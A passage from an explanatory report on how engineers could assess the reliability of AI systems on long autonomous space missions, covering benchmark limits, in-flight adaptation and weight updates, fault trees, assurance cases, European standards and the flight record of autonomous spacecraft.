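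Good results can also depend on software tailored to particular games. In one experiment, researchers built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 using only three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one. Engineers who had tested only the more favourable game would have badly overestimated the system.

Hidden games become less novel over time, even if nobody leaks them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour codes of earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention them. Gemini's training data probably included many such puzzles. Developers can now generate many games in the new format and train on those too. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's result, but a high score in September is weaker evidence of how a system handles unforeseen conditions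 than the same score would have been in March.

According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part of the foundation's 2026 contest with 72.56%. All the winning systems can run offline, which is encouraging for machines without a link to Earth. But the contest had a related limitation, because the contestants, unlike the probe's engineers, knew what type of challenge to prepare for.

### From games to physical machines

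In ARC-AGI-3's games, the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent sees the exact state of the grid, which does not change while the agent thinks, and it can often undo a move or restart a level. A rover, by contrast, has noisy sensors, and its wheels may keep sinking while it plans its next move. ARC Prize warns that the games have closed-ended mechanics and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

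The computing needs also differ. Astra's 99.9% run used data-centre hardware and cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 a game. A probe could not carry such hardware, and if it were far from Earth, it could not wait for results from a data centre in an emergency.

Even for games of this type, 55 are too few for a strong claim about reliability. If an agent finishes all 55, its testers can be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than 5.3% of similar new games. If the probe met 40 new kinds of condition, as in the more favourable case above, and had a 5.3% chance of failing fatally in each, it would have an 11% chance of getting through them all.

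To claim with 95% confidence that the probe has a 95% chance of surviving 40 new kinds of conditions, engineers would need to test it on about 2,340 hidden kinds without a failure. A program can generate thousands of variants in an afternoon, but 1,000 variants of a dust storm are still one kind of condition. The evaluation team would have to think of 2,340 different kinds, and they would have to resemble what the probe will encounter on the mission.

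## Assessing systems that adapt during the mission

Engineers can't list every condition a probe will meet, so they may want it to adapt to what it finds. How much of the test evidence is still valid after it adapts depends on what changes in the system.

| Kind of adaptation | What changes | What drives the change | What engineers can verify before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting controller settings | A few numbers | The gap between expected and actual motion | Behaviour across the permitted range |
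| Choosing among learned behaviours | Which stored behaviour runs | Measured performance, such as walking speed | Each stored behaviour, and the search on simulated damage |
| Inferring the situation with fixed weights | An internal estimate of the conditions | Recent sensor readings and actions | The complete frozen program |
| Updating weights | The network itself | Labels, rewards or the network's own predictions | The starting network and the learning rule, but not every later version |

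### Adjusting a few controller settings

A controller's gain determines how strongly it corrects an error. A rocket responds sluggishly if the gain is too low and oscillates if it is too high. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes aircraft tests of an algorithm that NASA developed for its Space Launch System rocket. The algorithm multiplies the autopilot's overall gain by a factor that changes in flight. For example, it lowers the gain if steering starts to make the rocket's structure vibrate.

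When a rocket's control system adjusts only one gain within fixed limits, engineers can check it fairly thoroughly by testing the rocket's stability at many gains in that range. They also have to test the rule that changes the gain, because a system that is stable at every constant gain can still become unstable if the gain varies quickly.

In tests completed in April 1999, NASA used a pre-trained neural network to estimate how an F-15 responded to its controls, and the pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional mode, according to Tech Briefs. In 2006, NASA let a network learn during flight while engineers imposed artificial failures on the aircraft. In 2011, the agency made ten research flights on an F/A-18 with simpler adaptive controllers, the simplest of which adjusted one parameter for pitch and one for roll. The simulated failures in these flights included a jammed tail surface.

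The simpler design improved handling about as much as the earlier neural network had, but the flights revealed several harmful interactions between the pilot and the adaptive controller. Although a probe has no pilot, two adaptive parts could interfere with each other in a similar way, so engineers need to test them together.

### Choosing among behaviours learned beforehand

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 ways of walking before it was damaged. They described each gait by the share of time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations. For each combination, a program searched in simulation for the fastest gait.

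When the real robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries a promising gait and measures its speed with its depth camera. It revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, for example, the predictions for other gaits that use that leg fall too. The search ends when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any gait.

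| Damage | Speed with a standard gait | Median speed after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The standard gait reaches 0.24 m/s on an undamaged robot. Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the method for each kind of damage, and recovery typically took about a minute and eight attempts at walking. The method also worked on a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage.

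The method works without a diagnosis of the damage, so it can handle damage that nobody listed in advance. The robot still needs a stored gait that works after the damage, a correct measurement of its speed and a safe place to experiment.

### Inferring the situation with fixed weights

A robot can avoid most of this experimenting if it has learned beforehand how to recognise its conditions. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. One network controls the legs, and during training it receives eight numbers that summarise conditions such as friction and the weight of the load. The real robot can't measure these conditions directly, so the other network estimates the eight numbers ten times a second from the last half-second of movements and commands. Both networks' weights stay fixed while the robot operates.

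The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and 80% crossing piles of cement or pebbles. Its training had included no stairs, sinking ground or obstructive vegetation. Kumar and colleagues compare its response time of under a second with the four to eight minutes of walking data that an earlier method needed.

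They also say that the training conditions should cover whatever the robot will meet. In simulation, they trained the robot with loads of up to 6 kg and tested it with loads of up to 7 kg. The steps differed more from the training conditions, and the robot failed on them in three out of ten trials.

The whole program is frozen, so the test lengths calculated for a frozen component still apply, as long as each test supplies realistic sequences of inputs. A single bad reading drops out of this robot's history after half a second, whereas a bad weight update remains until something removes it.

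### Why updated weights need new evidence

A weight update during the mission can change the network's answer to any input, just as retraining on the ground can. If the five-year probe updates its weights every week, it will run about 260 new versions, each for only about 10,000 decisions. One version's clean record is evidence of the next version's reliability only if there is reason to believe the new version is no worse.

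If the two versions agree on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison:

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}+P(\text{old right, new wrong})-P(\text{old wrong, new right}).$$

Engineers can therefore run both versions on the same pictures and label only those on which the answers differ. If the answers differ on 20 of 10,000 pictures, only those 20 need labels.

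Without any labels, the engineers can still use the total disagreement rate $D$, because

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+D.$$

The probe's target of $1.95\times10^{-8}$, however, would require $D$ to be below one in 51 million. An update that changed so few answers would probably change none of the mission's 2.63 million decisions, so making it would be pointless.

The "no worse than before" reasoning used to apply evidence from one environment to another could also be used to apply it from one version of the network to the next, but doubt accumulates with each update. If the engineers are 99.9% confident in each of 260 updates, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 77% confident that no update made the network worse.

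Alternatively, the engineers can treat the network and its learning rule as one fixed program whose memory includes the weights. They then test this program on complete simulated missions with learning switched on, and 59 missions without a failure support 95% reliability even though the weights change throughout. This avoids approving each version separately. But the simulator must also produce realistic data for the network to learn from, and a small early error in those data can lead to very different weights later.

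### Bounds, stored data, trials and rollback

Engineers can limit how far updates may change the network. If they can guarantee that no update will move any class's score by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, an answer can change only when the original network's top two scores are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If testers count every such close call as a failure, one test with no failures before launch covers all the permitted versions. However, adaptation can then correct mistakes only in these close calls. Limiting how far the weights move is easier, but a small change in the weights can still change important answers.

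A second safeguard is a set of labelled pictures that the learning rule never uses. Testing each new version on them can show whether the network has become worse at tasks it used to do well. But pictures from before launch provide little evidence about new conditions. Repeated testing also lets some harmful updates through by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, 13 out of 260 would pass on average. Using the old network's answers in place of fresh labels would make the test less reliable, because it would penalise a new version for correcting the old one's mistakes. Even with some fresh labels, there may be too few images to judge an update, as happened with Orbit-AWARE's rule for admitting new filters.

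A new version can also run for a time without controlling anything. *Model Management Service*, by Scholz and Mess, describes a plan to do this on the German satellite Eu:CROPIS, where uploaded models would look for anomalies and report them to the ground. Without labels, such a trial can show that the new version crashes or disagrees with the old one, but not which version is right. On a rover, the trial also can't show how the new version would handle the results of its own decisions, because the old version is still driving.

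If a new version fails after taking over, the system can return to an earlier one. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite whose flight computer starts from a read-only copy of its basic software after every power reset. A separate signal can restore the files on the satellite's AI computer to their state at launch. But something has to trigger the return, and a network that gives wrong outputs with high confidence may not set off an alarm. By then, the failure may also have done harm that restoring the software cannot undo, such as driving a rover into a sand trap.

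Reloading the weights from a protected copy corrects flipped bits, but learning also makes this safeguard less effective. After an update, the copy has to contain the new weights, so if an error corrupted the training, every reload would restore the corrupted weights.

### How continual adaptation can collapse

Many methods for updating weights without labels rely on the network's own predictions. Tent, one of the best known, adjusts the network to make it more confident in its answers. This can help with slightly unfamiliar pictures, but a network that answered "rock" to every picture with complete confidence would also meet the objective perfectly.

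In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier tests had been too short to reveal such problems. They built test runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the earlier standard sequence. In these runs, distortions such as blur and noise gradually replace one another. The two tests in the table are about equally difficult for the unchanged network.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy, shorter test | Accuracy, longer test |
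|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Keeps the network unchanged | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Normalisation only | Rescales signals to suit each batch of images | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | Increases confidence | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | Learns from an averaged copy of itself | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | Increases confidence, but skips uncertain and repetitive images | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | Adds a penalty to ETA for moving far from the original weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
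| RDumb | Returns to the original weights after every 1,000 updates | 46.5% | 38.9% |

An engineer choosing between ETA and EATA by their scores on the shorter test would have picked ETA, which later fell far below the unchanged network. EATA's penalty prevented this collapse, but with a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5% on the longer test, below the unchanged network's 42.0% and RDumb's 50.2%.

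Periodic resets succeed because they limit how long errors can accumulate, and they work without first detecting a failure. Press and colleagues update the weights after every 64 images. At one image a minute, the probe would update its weights about once an hour and return to the original weights every 44 days. Normalisation alone also improved accuracy considerably, without any learned changes that could accumulate.

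Later work has partly explained the collapse. In a common design, a "student" network learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's. After each update,

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

usually with $\beta=0.999$. The average smooths out brief errors, but the teacher takes over half of any lasting error within 693 updates, and then teaches it back to the student. On the probe's hourly schedule this would take about a month. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9999 stretches it to ten months, which is still much shorter than the mission.

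In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy, keeping the teacher fixed, with four methods on five long benchmarks at two batch sizes. The original methods ended at least one percentage point below the unchanged network in 21 of the 40 cases, while the versions with a fixed teacher did so in three.

The fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On a benchmark that repeats the same sequence of distorted images 20 times, CoTTA scored 52.8% with its averaged teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But the share of images that the original network got right and CoTTA got wrong kept rising with the averaged teacher, while it stayed level with the fixed one. In a related test, a teacher with $\beta=0.9999$ did better than a fixed one over 20 repetitions and much worse over 100.

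Resets also performed well in Sójka and colleagues' tests. With batches of 64 images, RDumb averaged 53.3% across the five benchmarks, while the best method with a fixed teacher averaged 50.4%. With batches of ten, the best fixed-teacher method averaged 48.8% and RDumb 46.2%.

All these methods have settings that engineers would struggle to choose without labels from the mission. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut CoTTA's accuracy on a ten-class image set from 56% to 10%, no better than guessing. The networks in these studies also make far more mistakes than the probe's network could. A more accurate network would learn from fewer wrong predictions and might stay accurate for longer, but the studies do not show how long it could safely keep learning.

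### Training a network in orbit

Lupu and colleagues trained the network on human labels rather than its own predictions. Their satellite orbits at about 500 km and carries a thermal camera and a small commercial graphics processor. They wanted the satellite to find the Moon in its pictures and turn towards it.

Before launch, Lupu and colleagues trained the network to imitate a larger vision network on about 14 million ordinary images. The satellite then photographed the Moon and sent the pictures to the ground, where people marked the Moon in 40 of them. The team uploaded only the labels, and in August 2025 the satellite trained the network on board. Sixty passes through the training data took about 13 minutes. They say this was the first training on a graphics processor aboard a free-flying spacecraft, although others had already trained models in orbit on different processors.

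The measure of training was the overlap between the marked area and the network's answer, divided by the total area that either covers. The network's average score exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Training used 75% of the pictures, validation 5% and testing 20%, so the test set had about eight pictures. Even if the network handled all eight well, that would give 95% confidence only that it would fail on less than about 31% of similar pictures.

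The team then used the network to steer the satellite. They measured the average distance between the Moon's estimated position and the centre of the picture over the first three minutes. All the runs in the table used weights from a second round of training in December.

| Run in January 2026 | Pictures per second | Control gain | Average pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 | 2 | 200 pixels |
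| 9 January | 1 | 2 | 580 pixels |
| 10 January | 2 | 1 | 177 pixels |
| 26 January | 2 | ½ | 7 pixels |
| 30 January | 2 | ½ | 14 pixels |

Since the weights did not change, the improvement came from engineers on the ground. They corrected the gain, which they had accidentally set to 2, making the satellite turn twice as far as it should have. They also reduced the delay between taking a picture and processing it. Two earlier attempts had failed, one because the program crashed and the other because the filter that tracked the Moon's position diverged.

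The pointing error also relies on the system's own estimate of where the Moon is, so it is not an independent measure. If the network had mistaken something else for the Moon, the satellite could have pointed at the wrong object and still recorded a small error. Thermal pictures from the last run show the Moon moving towards the centre, which makes such a mistake unlikely for that run.

The experiment shows that a small satellite can train a useful network, but it is weak evidence about reliability over years. The payload's storage drive was switched on for only about 45 hours in the first year, and the team did not test whether radiation had disturbed the processor's calculations. Training itself also caused a failure on the ground, where its short peaks in current shut down a test computer after about 30 seconds. An earlier stress test had not done this, although it used more power on average.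 The team solved the problem by limiting the processor's power.

### Retraining WorldFloods on the ground

*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes the WorldFloods payload, software that maps floodwater from orbit and received its update by radio. The team had trained its networks on images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which show details as small as 10 metres. The payload flew on a satellite launched in June 2021, whose camera could resolve only about a kilometre. The network they tested produced mostly random noise on that camera's images.

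The team first tried to adapt the networks without labels, by matching the colours of the two cameras and by training on blurred Sentinel-2 pictures. Neither worked well enough. They then downloaded four pictures from the satellite's camera, labelled the water, land and cloud by hand, and retrained the networks on the ground. They evaluated the networks by repeatedly training on three of the pictures and testing on the fourth. They cut the pictures into 5,048 overlapping tiles, but these came from only four scenes.

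The mission limited uploads to 500 kilobytes, so the team chose a small network over versions 16 and 28 times larger. After the upload, the network produced a good water map in orbit, although it wrongly marked some areas near a corner of the image as water.

Both teams needed people to label pictures from the actual camera. Retraining on the ground let the WorldFloods team test the exact network before sending it. Lupu and colleagues saved radio capacity by sending 172 kilobytes of labels instead of 6.5 megabytes of weights. They could have regained some of the ability to test the network by repeating the training on an identical computer on Earth, which had the same pictures and labels. Neither approach would help a probe that had lost contact with the ground.

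### When adaptation lowers the total risk

If conditions don't change during a mission, weight updates can only add risk unless they correct mistakes the network had at launch. If conditions drift, whether updating the weights is safer than freezing them depends on how fast the frozen network's failure rate rises and how much risk each update adds.

In the earlier example, the failure rate starts at 0.01 a year and doubles every year. The table gives five-year reliability if each update restores the original rate but also has a fixed chance of introducing an error that ends the mission.

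| Updates | No drift, 0.1% risk per update | Doubling rate, 0.1% risk per update | Doubling rate, 1% risk per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Every year | 94.7% | 92.7% | 89.4% |
| Every month | 89.7% | 89.5% | 52.5% |
| Every week | 73.3% | 73.3% | 7.0% |

With this much drift, a yearly update is worthwhile unless its risk exceeds about 9%. If each update carries a 0.1% risk, weekly updates are better than none but much worse than yearly ones. The calculation is biased towards adaptation because it assumes that an update restores the original failure rate, which may not happen without fresh labels.

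A system can avoid much of the risk of adapting by doing so only when something has clearly gone wrong. Suppose a walking robot has a 10% chance of damage that would end its mission if it kept its usual gait, and adapting by trial and error saves the mission in 80% of those cases. Adaptation then reduces the risk of loss from 10% to 2%. If false alarms trigger trial and error five times on a healthy robot, with a 0.1% risk of loss each time, they add about 0.5 percentage points.

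Engineers can test which design is safer by running both through the same simulated missions and counting the missions that only one survives. In the doubling example, yearly updates with a 0.1% risk lower the chance of loss by about 29 percentage points. If the adaptive design survived every mission that the frozen one did, it would be the only survivor in about five of 17 missions. If the designs were equally safe, five missions with only one survivor would all favour the adaptive design only once in 32 times. Comparing the designs can therefore take much less testing than showing that either is 95% reliable.

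The missions should last the full five years, because a collapse may come late. Some should involve no drift, so that the test also measures the harm from unnecessary updates. Others should include faults in the signals that drive the adaptation, such as a depth camera that reports the wrong speed.

A probe with a link to Earth can continue the comparison in flight by running the original network beside the updated one and sending back the pictures on which they disagree. People can then label those pictures and decide which network should stay in control. They would still need a random sample of the other pictures, because looking only at disagreements misses the mistakes that both networks make.

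## Combining the estimates into a claim about the whole mission

Wrong decisions, drift, radiation, failed recoveries and a dead battery can each end a mission. For the five-year probe, a single allowance of about 0.05 expected fatal failures covers all of these causes. Its engineers therefore divide the allowance among the causes, estimate the expected fatal failures from each, and add up the estimates.

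### Adding up the causes

If the causes are independent and any one of them can end the mission, the probe survives only if none of them strikes. The probabilities of surviving each cause multiply, so the failure rates add:

$$R(T)=\exp\left(-\sum_i\int_0^T h_i(t)\,dt\right).$$

The probe's engineers might divide their allowance like this:

| Cause | Expected fatal failures | What the share permits |
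|---|---|---|
| Parts without AI, such as batteries | 0.015 | A 1.5% chance of loss |
| Wrong decisions on expected inputs | 0.010 | One fatal mistake in 263 million decisions |
| Drift | 0.005 | An average rate of fatal mistakes 1.5 times the rate at launch |
| Radiation | 0.005 | One fatal fault in 200 missions |
| Failed recoveries from safe mode | 0.005 | One failed recovery in 1,400 |
| Unforeseen conditions | 0.010 | One fatal condition in 4,000, if the mission brings 40 |
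| Total | 0.050 | A mission reliability of 95.1% |

The share for unforeseen conditions is a margin chosen by judgement.

Showing with 95% confidence that wrong decisions stay within their share takes 300 clean simulated missions instead of 59. But the engineers don't have to prove each share separately. If $R_i$ is the chance of surviving cause $i$, and they run 59 missions for each cause, all the tests are clean with probability

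$$\prod_i R_i^{59}=R^{59}.$$

This is below 5% whenever $R$ is 95% or less, however the risk is divided among the causes. So 59 clean missions per cause support the claim about the whole mission if engineers can reproduce every cause in a test and the causes do not affect one another. The first requirement is not met for unforeseen conditions, because engineers cannot reproduce them in a test.

The chance of losing the probe can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate causes, so reliability is at least 95.0% however the causes are related. If the causes tended to occur on the same missions, fewer missions would fail, and reliability could be as high as 98.5%.

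One cause of failure may raise the rate of another. A solar storm can force the probe into safe mode and also corrupt the software that should bring it out, so a recovery rate measured in quiet conditions would be too high. Dependence between failures can also greatly increase the risk of a loss that requires several protections to fail together, as with networks that vote.

### From a mission target to a required error rate

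Dong and colleagues propose a procedure for working out how reliable a network has to be, and apply it to simulated autonomous underwater vehicles:

1. *Look for hazards.* In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team takes each intended behaviour and asks what would happen with "no", "too much" or "too little" of it. Too little distance from a structure, for example, could mean a collision.
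2. *Link causes to consequences.* One deviation can have several causes and several outcomes, so the team writes out the chain of events for each.
3. *Draw a fault tree.* The loss goes at the top and the failures of individual components at the bottom, including particular kinds of misclassification. Logic gates between them show which combinations lead to the loss.
4. *Divide the target.* Engineers set the acceptable probability at the top and try different probabilities at the bottom until they find a practical combination. If the network can't reach its figure, they retrain it or improve another part.

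A remedy found in the first step can create new safety requirements, so the team may have to repeat the study.

Suppose a vehicle inspects an underwater structure for a year, and its sponsors accept a 1% chance that it will be lost by hitting something its camera network should have detected. It meets 200 obstacles, and its sonar detects 98% of them in time. The vehicle hits an obstacle only if the network and the sonar both miss it, so an AND gate joins these two events in the tree. On average, four obstacles get past the sonar, so the network may miss at most one in 400.

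At one picture a minute, the network makes about 526,000 decisions in the year. If every wrong answer sank the vehicle, the limit would be one wrong answer in 53 million. The tree allows far more mistakes because most of them do not lead to a collision. Mistaking clear water for an obstacle only wastes time and battery power, and missing an obstacle does no harm if the sonar detects it. If the network and the sonar both miss an obstacle, it may still be visible in the next picture, while there is time to turn.

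However, the limit of one in 400 applies to the obstacles that the sonar misses. A thin net might be hard for both sensors to detect. If the network missed one obstacle in 400 overall, but the sonar also missed every one of those, the network would miss one in eight of the obstacles that the sonar misses, and the chance of a collision would be 39% instead of 1%. Testers would therefore need about 1,200 clean encounters with the kinds of obstacle that the sonar misses, and encounters with other obstacles would not count.

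Engineers then compare the required rate with an estimate, such as the one from Dong and colleagues' cell-based model. The estimate must count only missed obstacles, not harmless false alarms.

The number at the top of the tree also needs a basis. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while a British principle requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For many systems with learned components, they consider a comparison with average human performance promising. That comparison suits self-driving cars but not distant probes, which nobody could steer by hand. Comparable spacecraft without AI would be a better standard for probes.

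### The assurance case

An assurance case gives the reasons to believe that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. The law requires one in some industries, including nuclear energy in Britain. In the form that Dong and colleagues use, each claim rests on an argument, which rests on narrower claims or on evidence.

Their template starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Since this is vague, they replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. They then have to argue separately that the requirements are clear, complete and strict enough. The fault tree divides the numerical requirements among the components. At the bottom of the argument, the claim about the network's error rate rests on the operational profile, the robustness tests and the steps that combine them.

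A reviewer can see from the structure which assumptions the conclusion depends on. For a probe, the weakest would probably be that the fault tree is sufficient, because the tree contains only hazards that somebody thought of. Dong and colleagues include this claim in the template but treat the full argument for it as out of scope.

### Carrying doubt through the calculation

If an assumption in the assurance case is false, the true failure rate may be much higher than the calculated one. Suppose the probe's engineers calculate a rate of 0.01 a year and are 90% confident in the argument behind it. If the argument is wrong, the rate is 0.5 a year. The chance of surviving five years is then

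$$0.9\,e^{-0.05}+0.1\,e^{-2.5}=86\%.$$

Engineers who ignored their doubt would report 95%. Averaging the two rates before calculating reliability would give 0.059 fatal failures a year and a reliability of only 74%. That is too low because the high rate implies 2.5 fatal failures in five years, and averaging includes them all even though a probe can only be lost once.

With these two rates, the mission meets its 95% target only if the chance that the argument is wrong is below about one in 700. Running more simulations won't lower that chance if the doubt is about the simulator's accuracy.

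Sending a second probe of the same design also helps less than it would if the two probes failed independently, because a false assumption would apply to both. The probability that at least one survives is 91%, compared with 98% if their failures were independent.

A record of survival does reduce the doubt. A probe with the high rate has only a 22% chance of lasting three years, compared with 97% for one with the low rate. If the probe is still working after three years, the chance that it has the high rate falls from 10% to

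$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-1.5}}{0.1\,e^{-1.5}+0.9\,e^{-0.03}}=2.5\%,$$

and its chance of surviving the remaining two years is 96.5%.

This reassurance depends on the rates staying constant. Suppose the bad case is a probe whose rate is 0.01 a year for three years and then jumps to 0.5, perhaps because the rover it carries reaches new terrain. Both kinds of probe are then equally likely to survive the first three years, so engineers can't tell from a probe's survival which kind it is. The chance of the bad case is still 10%, and the chance of surviving the last two years is 92%. Engineers who took the first three years as evidence of a constant rate would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

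### What European space standards ask for

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) provides guidance for European missions. ECSS is the body through which the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations develop common standards. The handbook covers how to select and check data, train and test a network, and use it inside a "safety cage". Like the simplex design, a safety cage runs other processes in parallel with the network to keep the system away from catastrophic states.

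The ECSS handbook supports standards but is not a standard. ECSS wrote its existing software quality rules for deterministic control programs and acknowledges that they don't suit systems that learn. As of November 2024, neither the European Space Agency nor other space agencies had a finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. The handbook also doesn't cover software in ECSS's highest criticality category. That category is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by causing deaths, so an uncrewed probe's software would normally fall outside it.

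The ECSS handbook's rule of thumb for accuracy uses the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. The handbook suggests treating a score above 0.9 as very good and discarding algorithms below 0.8, but stresses that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application, so much is left to the project. A network that scores 0.9 on both shares misses one obstacle in ten. On the underwater vehicle, that would mean a 33% chance of a collision, even if the network's misses were independent of the sonar's.

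Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*, describe a standard that one project set for itself. Their company, Mission Control in Canada, planned a small satellite called Persistence whose networks would label types of land cover. Before uploading a new network, engineers check that:

- the training pictures resemble the satellite's own in resolution, altitude and orientation, and include every class;
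- the network is right at least 70% of the time;
- someone has measured its response to pictures from another satellite with the same type of camera;
- accuracy levels off above 70% when they repeatedly train on the data collected so far and test on the next block;
- the network runs on a copy of the flight hardware.

The fourth check is a useful simulation of a mission with regular retraining, but it can only detect changes already in the data. An accuracy limit of 70% is reasonable for land-cover maps, where a wrong label doesn't harm the satellite, but the same checks would need a far stricter limit for the probe.

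### The flight record

Several spacecraft have already made decisions without waiting for the ground. They differ in how long they did so, what they could decide and how much help they had.

| System | Duration | Authority | Ground support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on NASA's Deep Space 1 | Parts of a few days in May 1999 | Planned activities and commanded the spacecraft | Engineers diagnosed a software deadlock and prepared a new run |
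| Autonomous Sciencecraft on NASA's EO-1 | More than 12 years, until 2017 | Chose and scheduled observations of events such as eruptions | Regular contact, with new goals and software from the ground |
| AEGIS on the Mars rover Curiosity | Since 2016 | Chooses rocks for a laser instrument | Scientists set the criteria, and people plan the rover's work |
| Neural controller on the German satellite InnoCube | Minutes, in its first test in October 2025 | Turned the satellite | Engineers tested it during a ground contact |
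| Moon-tracking network on Lupu and colleagues' satellite | Short runs in January 2026 | Located the Moon for the controller that turned the satellite | Engineers corrected the controller between runs |

The systems that ran for years had limited authority. Choosing a bad rock wastes a measurement but does not endanger the rover. Remote Agent had much more control, but only briefly, and the deadlock had not appeared in its ground tests. All three older systems also relied mainly on models and rules that people had written, so their records provide little evidence about how a learned component fails.

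Neural networks have controlled satellites only recently and, as far as published results show, only for short periods. AFRL added another example when it uploaded a neural controller in July 2026. Ten minutes without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 18 an hour. Assuming a constant failure rate, 12 years without a serious mistake would support a claim of only 29% reliability over five years.

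Announcements of success can also mean little more than that a system is running. In July 2024, NASA's Stennis Space Center declared primary mission success for an autonomy payload on a commercial satellite, and the center's director described the payload as "active and operational". That is an achievement for a first flight, but it does not establish a failure rate.

Reports of autonomy may also understate the work done on the ground. In November 2026, Caltech announced that its robot had assembled part of an antenna frame in orbit. The robot added one section to the two that were complete at launch, and the planned antenna needs 11. *Caltech's ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that engineers on Earth had to find out why the assembly sequence had run into trouble and send a workaround. For a mission without ground support, a problem that needs this kind of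 help should count as a failure, even if the robot then finishes the job.

The flight record has no direct comparison between maintained and frozen networks. Persistence was designed to provide one, and Bonham-Carter and colleagues planned to retrain some networks during a year in orbit and leave others as they were at launch. At an accuracy near 70%, the effects of drift would be easy to measure. About 1,400 independent labelled pictures from each of two periods would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%. A year in Earth orbit would still not show how a much more accurate network changes over five years in deep space.

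### AstroForge's plan to remove ground commands

AstroForge plans to give its AI model, Solo, authority in two stages. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* describes Solo as an addition to the company's conventional flight software. Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next.

Solo will first fly on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft that will try to photograph a metallic asteroid and perhaps land on it. During that flight, Solo will only propose decisions while engineers keep control. In 2027, Solo is to run Autonomy-1, a mission in Earth orbit that will receive no commands after separating from its rocket. According to Clubic, Autonomy-1 will operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun and send its data to the ground.

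The first stage is probably running late. In June 2026, AstroForge was advertising a launch in late 2026. But DeepSpace-2 is due to share a launch with IM-3, a Moon lander built by Intuitive Machines, and Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA's schedule now lists IM-3 for early 2027. Intuitive Machines is also aligning the lander's schedule with a satellite planned for March or April. If Autonomy-1 keeps its 2027 date, a delay to DeepSpace-2 would leave less time to learn from the trial.

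Running a system without authority to act, often called shadow mode, is an easy way to find common problems. If Solo read each sensor once a minute and gave a false alarm on one reading in a million, it would raise about 3.6 false alarms a day. Engineers would notice within days, and no false alarm could harm the spacecraft.

The trial would provide much less evidence about rare emergencies. If it lasted six months, Solo would make about 263,000 proposals at one a minute. If none were dangerous, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 88,000 proposals would be. But nearly all of these proposals would be to carry on as normal. Past interplanetary spacecraft entered safe mode once every 245 days on average, so the trial would probably include at most one or two anomalies that serious, and quite possibly none.

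A disagreement between Solo and the engineers doesn't show who is right, and Solo never has to handle the consequences of its own decisions. The same is true of a new network that runs beside the old one. On Lupu and colleagues' satellite, a shadow test that checked only whether the network located the Moon correctly would have missed the wrong control gain.

Autonomy-1 will test those consequences, but it is only one mission. A success would be 1.9 times as likely at a mission reliability of 95% as at 50%, so it would be weak evidence for the higher figure. A loss caused by Solo would be stronger evidence for the lower figure, because it would be ten times as likely at 50% as at 95%.

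However, the cause of a loss might be hard to establish. Autonomy-1 will fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket, and a rocket failure would provide no evidence about Solo. AstroForge's earlier spacecraft, Brokkr-1 and Odin, also had problems, according to Wall, so ordinary hardware could fail before Solo faces a difficult decision. To learn as much as possible, the company would have to record Solo's decisions in detail and define success before launch, including how long the mission must last and whether a rescue command would count as a failure.

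Most of the doubt about a longer mission would remain after a success. In the example with two possible failure rates, one year of survival lowers the chance of the high rate only from 10% to 6.4%. Autonomy-1 will also operate in Earth orbit, so applying its record to an asteroid mission would require evidence that deep space is no harder for Solo.
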